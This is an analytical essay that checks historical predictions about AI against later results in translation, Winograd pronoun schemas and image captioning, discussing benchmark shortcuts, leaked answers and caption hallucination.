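Models trained on more than translation now lead across many languages and kinds of text. Most of the teams at WMT in 2025 built their systems on large language models, often by training them further on translations. NLLB, a network Meta built in 2022 solely for translation, scored 24.1 in Icelandic and 53.5 in Serbian, while Gemini scored 77.6 and 94.2. Similarly, Kanojia and colleagues found in 2026 that the translations they chose rated as well as the strongest entries when they came from one of the leading general models, and up to 17 points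 lower when they came from other models.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of broad knowledge. NLLB is older and was built to translate single sentences, while the general models are larger and take in whole documents. Nobody seems to have trained two equally large networks on equal amounts of text, one of them only on translations. Even that experiment would be hard to interpret, since translated text also contains many facts about the world. Specialised models also sometimes win. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that a small model trained for the task beat GPT-5.2 at correcting translations of scientific texts into Turkish, though both fell well short of experts in following the prescribed terminology.

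Breadth hasn't removed all the hard cases either. Kocmi and colleagues summarise a set of 465 items, similar to exercises for student translators, on which the best English–Russian systems still struggled when they had to understand a sentence deeply and rephrase it. They often kept the English word order, as beginners do. Another set used first-person product reviews. Russian and Serbian often mark the writer's gender where English doesn't, so a human translator would also have to guess, but these systems guessed from a stereotype. Most made the writer a man. Some were balanced overall, but only because they chose men for some kinds of product and women for others.

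### The scores

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver, 1949: translation with a known rate of error is attainable, perfect translation is not | Machines translate many texts well, and neither they nor people do it perfectly | Aged well |
| Weaver, 1949: enough neighbouring words will settle a word's meaning | Wider context helped greatly, but the systems also bring knowledge from training | Aged well in part |
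| Bar-Hillel, 1960, first premise: choosing the sense of "pen" requires knowledge of sizes | Other clues are enough for his story, but not for the inkstand pair | Aged well in part |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960, second premise: no program can supply such knowledge | Language models learn much of it from text | Aged badly |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960, third premise: such sentences sometimes occur | They do | Aged well |
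| Bar-Hillel, 1960, conclusion: machines will never match qualified translators unaided | They do in several language pairs | Aged badly |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: machines that cannot learn will never translate well consistently | All the leading systems learn from examples | Aged well |
| Jelinek, 1988: performance improves without linguists | Learned systems replaced hand-written rules | Aged well |
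| Halevy and colleagues, 2009: simple models with more data win | More data won, with very complicated models | Aged well in part |
| Hassan and colleagues, 2018: parity on Chinese–English news | It held for the accuracy of single sentences | Aged well in part |
| Hofstadter, 2018: Google Translate does not understand what it translates | It missed the point of simple sentences | Aged well |
| Hofstadter, 2018: superb translation is extremely far away | Machines matched professionals on much ordinary prose within seven years, but not yet on published literature | Aged well in part |
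| Hofstadter, 2018: it will require human-like ideas, emotions and experience | Ordinary prose required no human life, and superb literary translation has yet to arrive | Not checkable |

Bar-Hillel was wrong mainly in thinking that a machine could not acquire the knowledge of the world that he said translation required. The systems that now translate best have a great deal of it. Hearst made a different mistake about chess. He named an ability that human experts rely on, but Deep Blue won without it.

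## Winograd schemas: pronouns that were meant to require common sense

To handle Bar-Hillel's sentences about the pen and the inkstand, a translator needs knowledge that the words don't supply. Terry Winograd, the author of SHRDLU, gave a simpler example in his 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "advocated" replaces "feared". The grammar is the same either way, so readers must be relying on something else, presumably their knowledge of why officials refuse permits.

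In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made of such pairs, which he named Winograd schemas. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern published the full proposal two years later in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. They wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a program can joke or change the subject when it can't answer a question. Each schema includes a plain question with two possible answers, and no expert has to judge the reply.

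### How to write a schema

The designers set these rules:

1. The sentence mentions two people, things or groups, followed by a pronoun that could refer to either.
2. It contains a special word, such as "feared". Replacing that word with an alternate, such as "advocated", reverses the answer.
3. Both versions are so easy for people that they hardly notice the ambiguity.
4. Knowing which nouns can go with the special word isn't enough. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" breaks this rule, since pills can't be pregnant.
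5. The schema is "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistic about a large body of text gives the answer away. In a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus because it was going so fast, the designers changed the racecar to a delivery truck, because people so often write about fast racecars.

A contestant sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun therefore gets half the answers right on average, the same as guessing.

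The fifth rule is the weak point, because nobody can list every statistic a machine might find in a large body of text. The rules also made schemas hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences.

### What the designers thought success would show

Levesque and his co-authors made a strong and a weak version of their claim. In the strong version, anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking "in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". In the weak version, it is very probably behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. The weak version is almost trivial, because if people answer schemas by thinking, then any correct answer is behaviour that would show thinking in a person, whatever produced it.

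They also believed that to pass, a system would need commonsense knowledge about space, time, emotions, social life and much else. They thought the most likely way to succeed was to write this knowledge down in a formal language and have a program reason with it. They didn't insist on this, and said that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it". But they found it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" would let a machine switch its answer between the councillors and the demonstrators.

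"The Winograd Schema Challenge" argued, against Searle, that a system without understanding could hardly produce such complex behaviour and still fit inside the universe. Block's arithmetic supports this claim for an hour of free conversation, but not for a question about one sentence with two possible answers.

Levesque (2014) asked in *On Our Best Behaviour* what we learn when a program produces a good semblance of intelligent behaviour by "cheap tricks" that seem to have little to do with intelligence. He rejected both the reply that intelligence is just a bag of tricks and the reply that behaviour is a poor guide to intelligence. He held that the science of AI should study intelligent behaviour itself and what it depends on, rather than a semblance of it. Of the three statements that can't all be true, he denied that the machine had done the task. A test of question-answering therefore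 had to be one that tricks couldn't pass, and he hoped that schemas would provide it.

### Warnings in advance

Several people told the designers that tricks would be enough to solve the schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) prints an email that Hofstadter sent to Davis on February 5, 2011. In it, Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". He made this dispensability claim eight years before a machine succeeded. Hofstadter and Davis had changed sides since their disagreement about chess.

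Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern in April 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the problem. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether success at schemas alone would convince them that a system was intelligent.

Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, thought it "extremely unlikely" that purely statistical methods would resolve hard pronouns. But if they did, he would be ready to believe that they were enough for intelligence in general. He also considered making contestants explain their answers, but decided against it. He expected that most people, if asked why a sack of potatoes had to be moved before the bag of flour under it, would just say that it was on top. Judges would also have to mark the explanations, and the test would lose its simplicity.

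### Comparing two sentences

The designers held their only contest in 2016. Because schemas were hard to write, the first round used 60 looser examples of ambiguous pronouns, mostly from published books, without the paired sentences. Six systems entered, and the best got 58% right. Someone guessing between two options would score at least that high about one time in eight. According to the official page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers awarded no prizes and never held the second round. On the 273 schema sentences, a system by the winning team scored 52.8%.

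Two years later, *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) reported better results with a method that needed no hand-written knowledge. Given "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," their program makes two new sentences, replacing "it" with "the trophy" in one and "the suitcase" in the other. A language model computes the probability of each sentence, and the program answers with the noun that replaced "it" in the more probable one.

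The model gets a sentence's probability by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it. Both sentences begin the same way, so only the part from the new noun onwards makes a difference. With invented numbers:

| Special word | Noun in place of "it" | P(noun, given the words before it) | P(rest of sentence, given everything before it) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
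| big | the trophy | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.00020 |
| big | the suitcase | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.00030 |
| small | the trophy | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.00004 |
| small | the suitcase | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.00060 |

If the program compares the products, it chooses the suitcase both times and gets the "big" sentence wrong, because the model assigns "suitcase" a higher probability at that point, whatever comes next. Trinh and Le therefore also compared only how probable the rest of the sentence is after each noun. In the table, this method correctly picks the trophy for "big" (0.010 against 0.006) and the suitcase for "small" (0.012 against 0.002). It generally did better on schemas.

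With 14 language models voting together, they reached 63.7%. They also looked for the words whose probability changed most when one noun replaced the other. In 97 of 133 questions, the special word was among the top two. They concluded that the system had "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". The analysis suggests that the models often responded to the right word, but the conclusion is far too generous, because a system that knew 27% of the answers and guessed the rest would score just as well.

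In October 2018, Saba replied in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* that data-driven methods could not be serious models of the common sense needed to resolve references. Within about a year, a data-driven system was close to human scores.

### From 64% to 90%

The later systems started from larger language models and usually fine-tuned them, or trained them further on examples of the task. RoBERTa, a model that learned by filling in missing words in text, brought the largest improvement. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, fine-tuned it on about 40,000 new schema-style questions and then tested it on the original set. RoBERTa still tried each noun in turn, but it compared scores it had learned to give instead of sentence probabilities.

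| System or group | Year | Score on the original set |
|---|---|---|
| System by the 2016 contest winners | 2016 | 52.8% |
| Hand-written rules with web searches | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Trinh and Le's 14 language models | 2018 | 63.7% |
| GPT-2, without fine-tuning | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on other pronoun questions | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 2020 | 88.3% |
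| People, tested on 143 schemas | 2015 | 92.1% |
| People, majority vote of three | 2019 | 96.5% |

RoBERTa came within about two points of one human score and six of the other. A third group of researchers mentioned a human score of 86.5% in a footnote but didn't describe how they got it. By the 2012 standard of near-human accuracy, machines had more or less solved the test.

### Which items leaked their answers?

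Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke the rule about statistics. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. The largest version of GPT-2 that they tested got 91.9% of these sentences right, but only 65.7% of the others.

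They also swapped the two candidates in the 131 sentences that still make sense after the change. If Emma doesn't pass the ball to Janie "although she saw that she was open", then Emma saw and Janie was open. Swapping the names reverses the correct answers. On these sentences, the accuracy of Trinh and Le's 14 models fell from 63.4% to 53.4% after the swap. The models changed their answer as they should in only 44% of cases, less often than if they had guessed at random. So they often chose the same candidate regardless of its role in the sentence. GPT-2's accuracy fell by about six points but stayed above chance.

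WinoGrande was an attempt to remove shortcuts automatically, including ones that people can't see. Paid online workers wrote the questions, and other workers checked them. Sakaguchi and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on 6,000 questions and used it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers. They trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random sample, to guess the answers from those lists. They threw out up to 500 of the questions that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few such questions were left.

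One of the discarded pairs was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A program can solve it by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loved. Discarding it seems fair, but the filter detects only that an answer is easy to read off RoBERTa's numbers, not whether those numbers reflect a quirk of the question-writers or something true about the world.

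On the filtered questions, people scored 94.0% and RoBERTa 79.1%. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the words near the blank scored 50.0%, so those words alone didn't give away the answers. But by 2021 a larger model had reached 91.3%. Kocijan and colleagues also point out that many of the remaining questions are bad. One mentions round tables and square tablecloths, then asks which were square.

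### Scoring both sentences of a pair

A reader who understands the trophy sentence should get both versions right. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, therefore gave a point only when a model answered both, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. They retrained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and got these results:

| Input | Single sentences, original set | Pairs, original set | Pairs, WinoGrande |
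|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 58.5% |
| Both candidates deleted from the sentence | 60.7% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The percentages in the top row mean that RoBERTa got 28 sentences wrong and failed 28 of the original set's 136 pairs. So each failed pair contained exactly one wrong answer, and RoBERTa must have chosen the same noun for both sentences. The special word made no difference to its choice in about a fifth of the pairs, and RoBERTa answered both sentences correctly in the rest.

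The second and third rows are partial-input tests. No person could sensibly answer "doesn't fit into because it is too large", yet RoBERTa beat chance on such fragments. If it solved every pair whose fragments give away the answers and guessed at the others, about a fifth of the original pairs have this flaw. RoBERTa may have memorized some answers, since the trophy sentence is all over the web and RoBERTa got it right from the fragments. When Elazar and colleagues left out the associative sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had found, the scores for the fragments dropped to 34.4% and 25.0% of pairs, but the score for whole sentences hardly changed (79.1%). Answers given away by fragments therefore explain only a small part of RoBERTa's success.

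Elazar and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion from another experiment. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun, blanked out the special word, and had models without fine-tuning choose between options such as "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, the best model got 20.8% of pairs right, below chance. They concluded that all the models performed randomly, and that most of the progress came from fine-tuning rather than common sense. But the same model got 54.8% of the non-associative pairs in the original set right, more than twice the chance level. They set this result aside because the original set leaks, though the leaks they had measured were too small to explain it.

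They also objected to fine-tuning. One original schema requires the knowledge that a steel ball can break a table, and one of WinoGrande's training questions includes the fact that a steel thing is harder than a wooden one. A model could pick up that fact in training without learning anything about styrofoam. Since there are far too many everyday facts to teach one by one, they argued that a model should get its common sense elsewhere and use the training questions only to learn the format. GPT-3 scored 88.3% without fine-tuning, which suggests that this was possible, although its training text included some of the test questions.

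### The designers' verdict

Two of the three designers, Davis and Morgenstern, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Its first author, Vid Kocijan, had built the BERT system in the table above as a graduate student. The paper describes Hovy's prediction as confirmed, which is a little generous for a score of 72.5%.

They concede that Hofstadter and the other critics were right and that solving schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. They write that the test was natural for people and easy to mark but did not measure what they wanted. They also admit that they had assumed, as Hearst had about chess, that machines would need the method people seem to use.

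Their best argument is that a model fine-tuned on pronouns may be unable to apply the same knowledge to other tasks. A person who knows that a large object won't fit in a small container can use that fact when reading about a trophy, pouring milk into a bottle or programming a robot to load crates. Other researchers had tested this in a small way by asking systems to choose between right and wrong explanations of the answers to schemas. Systems that answered correctly often couldn't pick the right explanation. Davis had rejected an explanation requirement in 2015, but he and his co-authors now thought that leaving it out might have hastened the schemas' defeat.

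But they go too far in saying it was a mistake to think that resolving pronouns requires commonsense knowledge. Their evidence is that language models resolve pronouns well while failing at common sense elsewhere. This shows that broad, reliable common sense isn't necessary, but it doesn't rule out that the models used the particular facts each schema calls for, such as that things too big for a container don't fit in it. A model that correctly changes its answer when "large" is replaced with "small" may well have learned that fact from text.

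### Newer models

*WinoWhat* (2025), a study of language models on WinoGrande, lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, which was shown a few sample questions first. This is below the human score of 94%, but GPT-4 was not fine-tuned on 40,000 similar questions. Nobody seems to have published paired scores on newly written schemas for the leading models of 2026. The old schemas are of little use for testing these models because the answers have been online for more than a decade.

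Related tests suggest some caution. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded general test questions without changing their meaning and found that language models' scores varied with the wording. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), which bears on the method of comparing probabilities, reports that language models' predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones. A model can pass a schema without making that distinction, because it only has to pick the likelier of two readings.

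### Did it ever need common sense?

"It never needed common sense" could be about the test, the systems of 2019 or pronouns in general.

Word statistics are enough to answer the 37 associative sentences in the Winograd test, and some others contain subtler clues to the answer. But for most of the test, nobody has found a shortcut that gets both sentences of a pair right.

The 2019 systems passed without broad common sense. RoBERTa ignored the special word in a fifth of the original pairs, failed on two fifths of WinoGrande's pairs, and could not use what it knew in a conversation. But it probably had some of the relevant knowledge, with gaps. By the tests used here, that is a narrow and unreliable understanding of the sentences, which is more than Trinh and Le's models had.

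The claim is unproven for pronouns in general. In all these tests, the answer is a noun printed in the sentence or just before it, but pronouns in ordinary speech often refer to something unnamed, as in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home". Translators also have to resolve pronouns. If a gardener prefers a shovel to a rake because "it" was poorly made, a German translator needs a feminine pronoun if "it" means the shovel and a masculine one if it means the rake. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which translation programs handled such sentences badly. Today's general models have much more knowledge to draw on, so even if they resolve every pronoun correctly, that can't show the knowledge was unnecessary.

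### The scores

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter, 2011: engineers will solve schemas without solving understanding | They did by 2019, but mainly with general language models rather than tricks for pronouns | Aged well in part |
| Hovy, 2011: a smart graduate student could solve it | One reached 72.5%, and a research team got to 90% the same year | Aged well in part |
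| Levesque and colleagues, 2012, strong version: whatever passes is very probably thinking as people do | RoBERTa nearly matched people but often ignored the deciding word | Aged badly |
| Levesque and colleagues, 2012, weak version: whatever passes behaves in a way that shows thinking in people | No result could contradict it | Not checkable |
| Levesque and colleagues, 2012: a system will need wide commonsense knowledge to pass | Patchy knowledge was enough | Aged badly |
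| Davis, 2015: statistical methods are extremely unlikely to succeed | They succeeded within five years | Aged badly |
| Davis, 2015: if they succeed at pronouns, they are enough for intelligence in general | The same kind of training later produced much more general systems | Aged well in part |
| Trinh and Le, 2018: their system has a good grasp of commonsense knowledge | It fell almost to chance when names traded places | Aged badly |
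| Saba, 2018: data-driven methods are not serious models for resolving references | They soon came close to human scores | Aged badly |
| Kocijan and colleagues, 2022: solving schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning | Systems that solved them couldn't reliably explain their answers | Aged well |
| Kocijan and colleagues, 2022: resolving pronouns doesn't require commonsense knowledge | Nobody has shown that the successful systems lacked the relevant facts | Not checkable |

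Davis's conditional claim deserves more credit than he and his co-authors gave it in 2022, when they called the outcome a defeat. He meant that a method good enough for pronouns would also be good enough for much of what people think requires deep knowledge, and training on large amounts of text turned out to be such a method. He had said he didn't mean that a program that resolves pronouns would itself be intelligent, which would have been wrong.

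## Image captioning: describing a picture and grasping it

Understanding a photograph can require a dozen everyday facts at once, whereas a Winograd schema usually requires one. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, gave an example in his blog post *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012). In the photograph, a man weighs himself in a locker room while Barack Obama, behind him, presses on the scale with one foot. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, dates the picture to August 2010 and identifies the man on the scale as Obama's trip director, Marvin Nicholson.

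Karpathy wrote that to see the joke, a viewer has to realise that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, and has to find a scale that takes up only a few white pixels. The viewer also has to infer the layout of the room from a flat picture to see that Obama's foot is on top of the scale, and has to know that pressing on a scale raises the reading. The other inferences are about what people think and feel. Nicholson can't see the foot and probably can't feel it, so the number will confuse him, and people are touchy about their weight. The people in the background know what is coming and find it funny, and it is funnier still because the person pressing on the scale is the president.

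Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with this task and wrote that "we are very, very far and this depresses me." He believed that many crucial pieces were missing, although some people thought that more data and a cleverer learning algorithm would be enough. He expected getting the right training data to be as much of a problem as drawing the inferences. He also suspected that computers might need embodiment, meaning years of experience acting in the world.

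### Captions and explanations

"Several men in suits in a locker room" would be an acceptable caption for this photograph. It is true, and a system could write it without knowing what a scale does or what Nicholson believes.

Captioning a picture could easily turn out not to require understanding it, but explaining the picture requires understanding almost by definition. A good explanation states what each person knows and what will happen next, and a tester would ask about the same things to find out whether someone understood the picture. A system that could explain one new picture after another, including doctored ones, would therefore pass the tests of understanding used here.

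People often treated the two tasks as one. In 1966, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told a student to connect a camera to a computer and get it to "describe what it sees" (Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016, *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering*). That instruction could mean either task.

### How the 2014 systems wrote captions

Early captioning programs detected objects and put their names into sentence templates. In November 2014, groups at Google and Stanford each announced a neural network that learned the whole task from examples. Karpathy and his supervisor, Fei-Fei Li, built the Stanford system two years after Karpathy's gloomy post.

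*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) describes the Google system, which has the encoder–decoder design of neural translation, with a picture in place of the source sentence. The encoder is an image network already trained to sort photographs into categories. The researchers discarded its final step, the choice of a category, and kept the list of numbers it computes just before that. The decoder, a language network, receives this list once, at the start, and then writes the caption one word at a time. The probability of a whole caption is the product of its words' probabilities, each given the picture and the words before it. Training adjusts the network to raise this product for captions that people wrote. The researchers also tried showing the decoder the picture again at every word, but the results got worse because the network fitted itself to accidental details of the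 training pictures.

The most probable opening words don't always lead to the most probable caption, so the program keeps several unfinished captions at once. Suppose it keeps two, "a giraffe" with a probability of 0.30 and "two giraffes" with 0.25 (the numbers are invented). If the next word is "standing" with probability 0.4 after the first and 0.6 after the second, the longer captions have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.15. "Two giraffes standing" is now the more probable caption, but a program that kept only the most probable opening would already have discarded "two giraffes".

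### What people said about them

The New York Times (2014) wrote in *Researchers Announce Advance in Image-Recognition Software* that the new software was "sometimes even mimicking human levels of understanding". Business Standard's headline was *A software that reads images as humans do*. Li told the Stanford Report that her system could explain an unknown image "in words and phrases that make sense", and called it an important milestone (Abate, 2014). Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, was more measured. He said in the Wall Street Journal's *Google Can Now Describe Your Cat Photos* (2014) that the software could capture the whole scene and produce "natural-looking text" to match.

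*Show and Tell* makes the modest claim that captioning needs a language model "in addition to visual understanding". It also predicts that learned systems will increase their lead over hand-designed ones as training sets grow.

*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) quotes a memoir in which Li later described one of the Stanford captions. A tourist's photograph showed a bronze statue of a man on a horse in a Spanish plaza, and the system captioned it "A man riding a horse down a street next to a building".

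### The contest of 2015

Both groups trained on COCO, a collection of more than 120,000 everyday photographs with five human captions each. In 2015 its organisers held a contest on new pictures. They ranked the entries by CIDEr, which compares short runs of words with those in the human captions, as BLEU does, but gives more weight to rarer and more informative ones. Human judges then assessed the most promising entries. In a second *Show and Tell* paper, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) compare their system, which tied for first place with Microsoft's, with captions by people:

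| Measure | Google's system | People |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.309 | 0.217 |
| CIDEr | 0.943 | 0.854 |
| Judged as good as a human caption, or better | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Judges took it for a person's work | 31.7% | 67.5% |
| Correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.84 |
| Detail, from 1 to 5 | 2.74 | 3.43 |

People came 13th out of 16 on BLEU because they notice different things. Zitnick and colleagues show nine captions for one photograph of a man with a beer. One mentions that he is using two hands, another his white T-shirt, and another his curly hair. Judges tend to like such details, but a detail that nobody else mentioned lowers a caption's BLEU score, and a network that writes the most probable caption leaves such details out.

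In the first version of the Google system, 80% of the captions appeared word for word in the training set. For the contest, the team reduced the number of unfinished captions the system kept at each step from 20 to 3. The share of repeated captions fell to 60%, and the scores rose.

### Borrowed captions

If most of the captions were copies anyway, a program might do as well by copying on purpose. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, built one. It never writes a sentence:

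1. An image network turns the new picture into a list of numbers.
2. The program finds the 90 training pictures with the most similar lists.
3. It collects their 450 captions.
4. It picks the caption that most resembles a large group of the others.

The fourth step matters most. If the neighbours all show surfers, one caption may mention a red wetsuit, but most will mention a man, a wave and a surfboard, so the program chooses a caption about those. A companion paper, *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015), explains that a sentence that fits many similar pictures is less likely to be wrong about the new one. A random caption from the most similar picture scored 11.2 on BLEU (here out of 100). A version of the four-step program scored 27.9 on the contest's test pictures. Against seven systems that wrote their own captions, it came second on both BLEU and CIDEr.

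Judges rated 27.6% of the borrowed captions as good as a human caption or better, compared with 34.0% of the new captions written by a Microsoft system. Zitnick and colleagues give lower figures, 21.6% for borrowed captions and 27.3% for the best system. In both comparisons, the rate for borrowed captions was about four fifths of the other system's.

The caption-copying program is the clearest evidence that a system could do well on the COCO benchmark without grasping what was happening in the pictures. It cannot represent that a giraffe is next to a tree or answer a question about the picture, and whether its caption is true depends on how closely the new scene resembles the ones it has captions for. When Devlin and colleagues sorted the test pictures by familiarity, copied captions scored higher than newly written ones on the most familiar pictures and lower on the least familiar.

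But the program did need to recognise kinds of scene. Its BLEU score was only 9.0 when an older image description based on contours and textures replaced the neural network's numbers. In May 2015, *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues) allowed for this when it argued that captioning might be less "AI-complete" than people had hoped, because "coarse scene-level understanding" together with word statistics was enough for reasonable captions.

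The judges passed people's captions more than twice as often as the best system's, so by their ratings machines had not done the task. Understanding may well account for part of that difference. The shorter claim, that captioning never needed understanding, is therefore too strong, and it also leaves out the recognition involved.

Agrawal and colleagues proposed a replacement test, in which a system answers questions about a picture. To collect hard questions, they asked online workers to write ones that would stump an imaginary smart robot. People answered 78% of the questions correctly when they saw the picture, 57% when they had only a caption and 33% with the question alone. A caption therefore leaves out much of what people can see, though people could guess a third of the answers. Zitnick and colleagues warned that systems might also find ways to pass this test without "true AI".

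### Things that weren't there

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues ran Karpathy's captioning code on three news photographs. It captioned a photograph of an airliner in the middle of a crash "an airplane is parked on the tarmac at an airport". Lake and colleagues presented the captions as examples of perceiving a scene without intuitive physics or psychology, which is close to what Karpathy, in his post, had said was missing. Three chosen pictures can't show how often this happened, but they show that a network can recognise the main object and miss the event.

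Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured a different error, the naming of objects that aren't in the picture. Their measure, CHAIR, has two forms:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

One system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a picture without a bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions is absent, so the first measure is 1/3. Another system left out the bench, and its caption was true. The false caption got a CIDEr score of 0.87, and the true one got 0.54.

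Across the systems tested, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an object that wasn't in the picture. For most systems, the rate was higher on pictures that combined objects in ways the training captions never had. Some researchers had also trained systems to maximise their CIDEr score directly. With this training, one system's score rose from 1.08 to 1.17, but the share of its captions that named an absent object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

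To find out where the errors came from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one network to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the earlier words alone. In one example, a captioning system wrongly added a fork to its description of a plate of broccoli. The image network had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word network's top prediction was "fork". The systems that added more nonexistent objects generally made errors more like the word network's. These systems were relying on which words usually go together, a shortcut that works when the picture is typical.

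Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to the long descriptions that current models write. But CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object and doesn't measure what the objects are doing, so it would give the caption about the parked airliner a perfect score.

### The scale and other famous pictures

Current models combine an image network with a large language model. The image network turns the picture into numbers, which the language model processes along with the words of the question. The language model was trained on a great deal of text about scales, body weight and practical jokes. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Karpathy, who worked there at the time, wrote on Twitter that it could explain the Obama photograph. He added that his post, or something based on it, might have been in the training data.

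That possibility makes the photograph a poor test for any later model. A better test would use an edited picture in which Obama's foot rests on the floor, which would remove the joke. A model that still explained the joke would be repeating a memorized explanation. Nobody seems to have published this test, but researchers have done much the same with optical illusions.

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles the other. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) includes a changed-input test with fake illusions, in which the two circles actually differ in size. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 tended to get the actual sizes wrong, even when they had answered correctly about the genuine illusion. In one example, the model mistook the fake for the genuine illusion and replied that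 the circles were equal.

Newer models do better on a similar test. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, with and without reasoning before the answer. On control pictures with a real difference of 10%, Haiku without reasoning picked the larger side 77% of the time, and the other three settings did so 99% or 100% of the time. A model that only recited "they are equal" could not have achieved these scores. On the genuine illusions, when asked about physical fact, the models gave the illusory answer in at most 13% of cases, and Sonnet did so in under 1%.

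When asked how the figure looks, the models went back to giving the illusory answers, even after the researchers had told them the true answer. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the circles do look unequal to people.

### When there is no picture

One partial-input test for these models is to remove the picture. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) replaced photographs with solid black and asked a model whether a sentence was true of the scene. Accuracy fell surprisingly little. Given a sentence about a man washing dishes, the model generated a description of a person at a sink, "actively engaged in washing dishes", as visual evidence.

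Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, including Fei-Fei Li, did this on a larger scale in *Mirage* (2026). They asked leading models of late 2025 questions about 200 pictures without supplying the pictures or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models confidently described the nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time, with details that included car number plates and medical diagnoses. A person would say that the attachment was missing. The models failed to cope with a changed case, but this doesn't show what they do when they have a picture.

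Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks without the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, GPT-5.1 got 48% of the questions right without pictures and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its score. Across all models and benchmarks, the average share kept was between 70% and 80%. These figures include lucky guesses, which matter a great deal on a test like VQA-RAD, where every answer is yes or no. But guessing can't explain how a small language model, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark without any X-rays, beat every leading model on held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of those questions evidently gives away many of the answers, as Zitnick and colleagues had feared.

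To get a fairer test, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. About a quarter of the questions survived:

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
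| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

Asadi and colleagues emphasise the drops, but the first row is also good evidence that the models use pictures. Neither model had answered any of those 428 questions correctly without the picture, and with it they got about 70% right. The microscopy scores are close to what guessing among five options would give, partly because the filter keeps the questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The models may also be bad at reading microscope images.

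In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) blurred or covered parts of pictures instead of removing them. The models' answers changed less than one would expect if they depended on fine visual detail. But their internal support for the right answer could weaken even when the answer stayed the same, so the picture had some influence that accuracy alone would not show.

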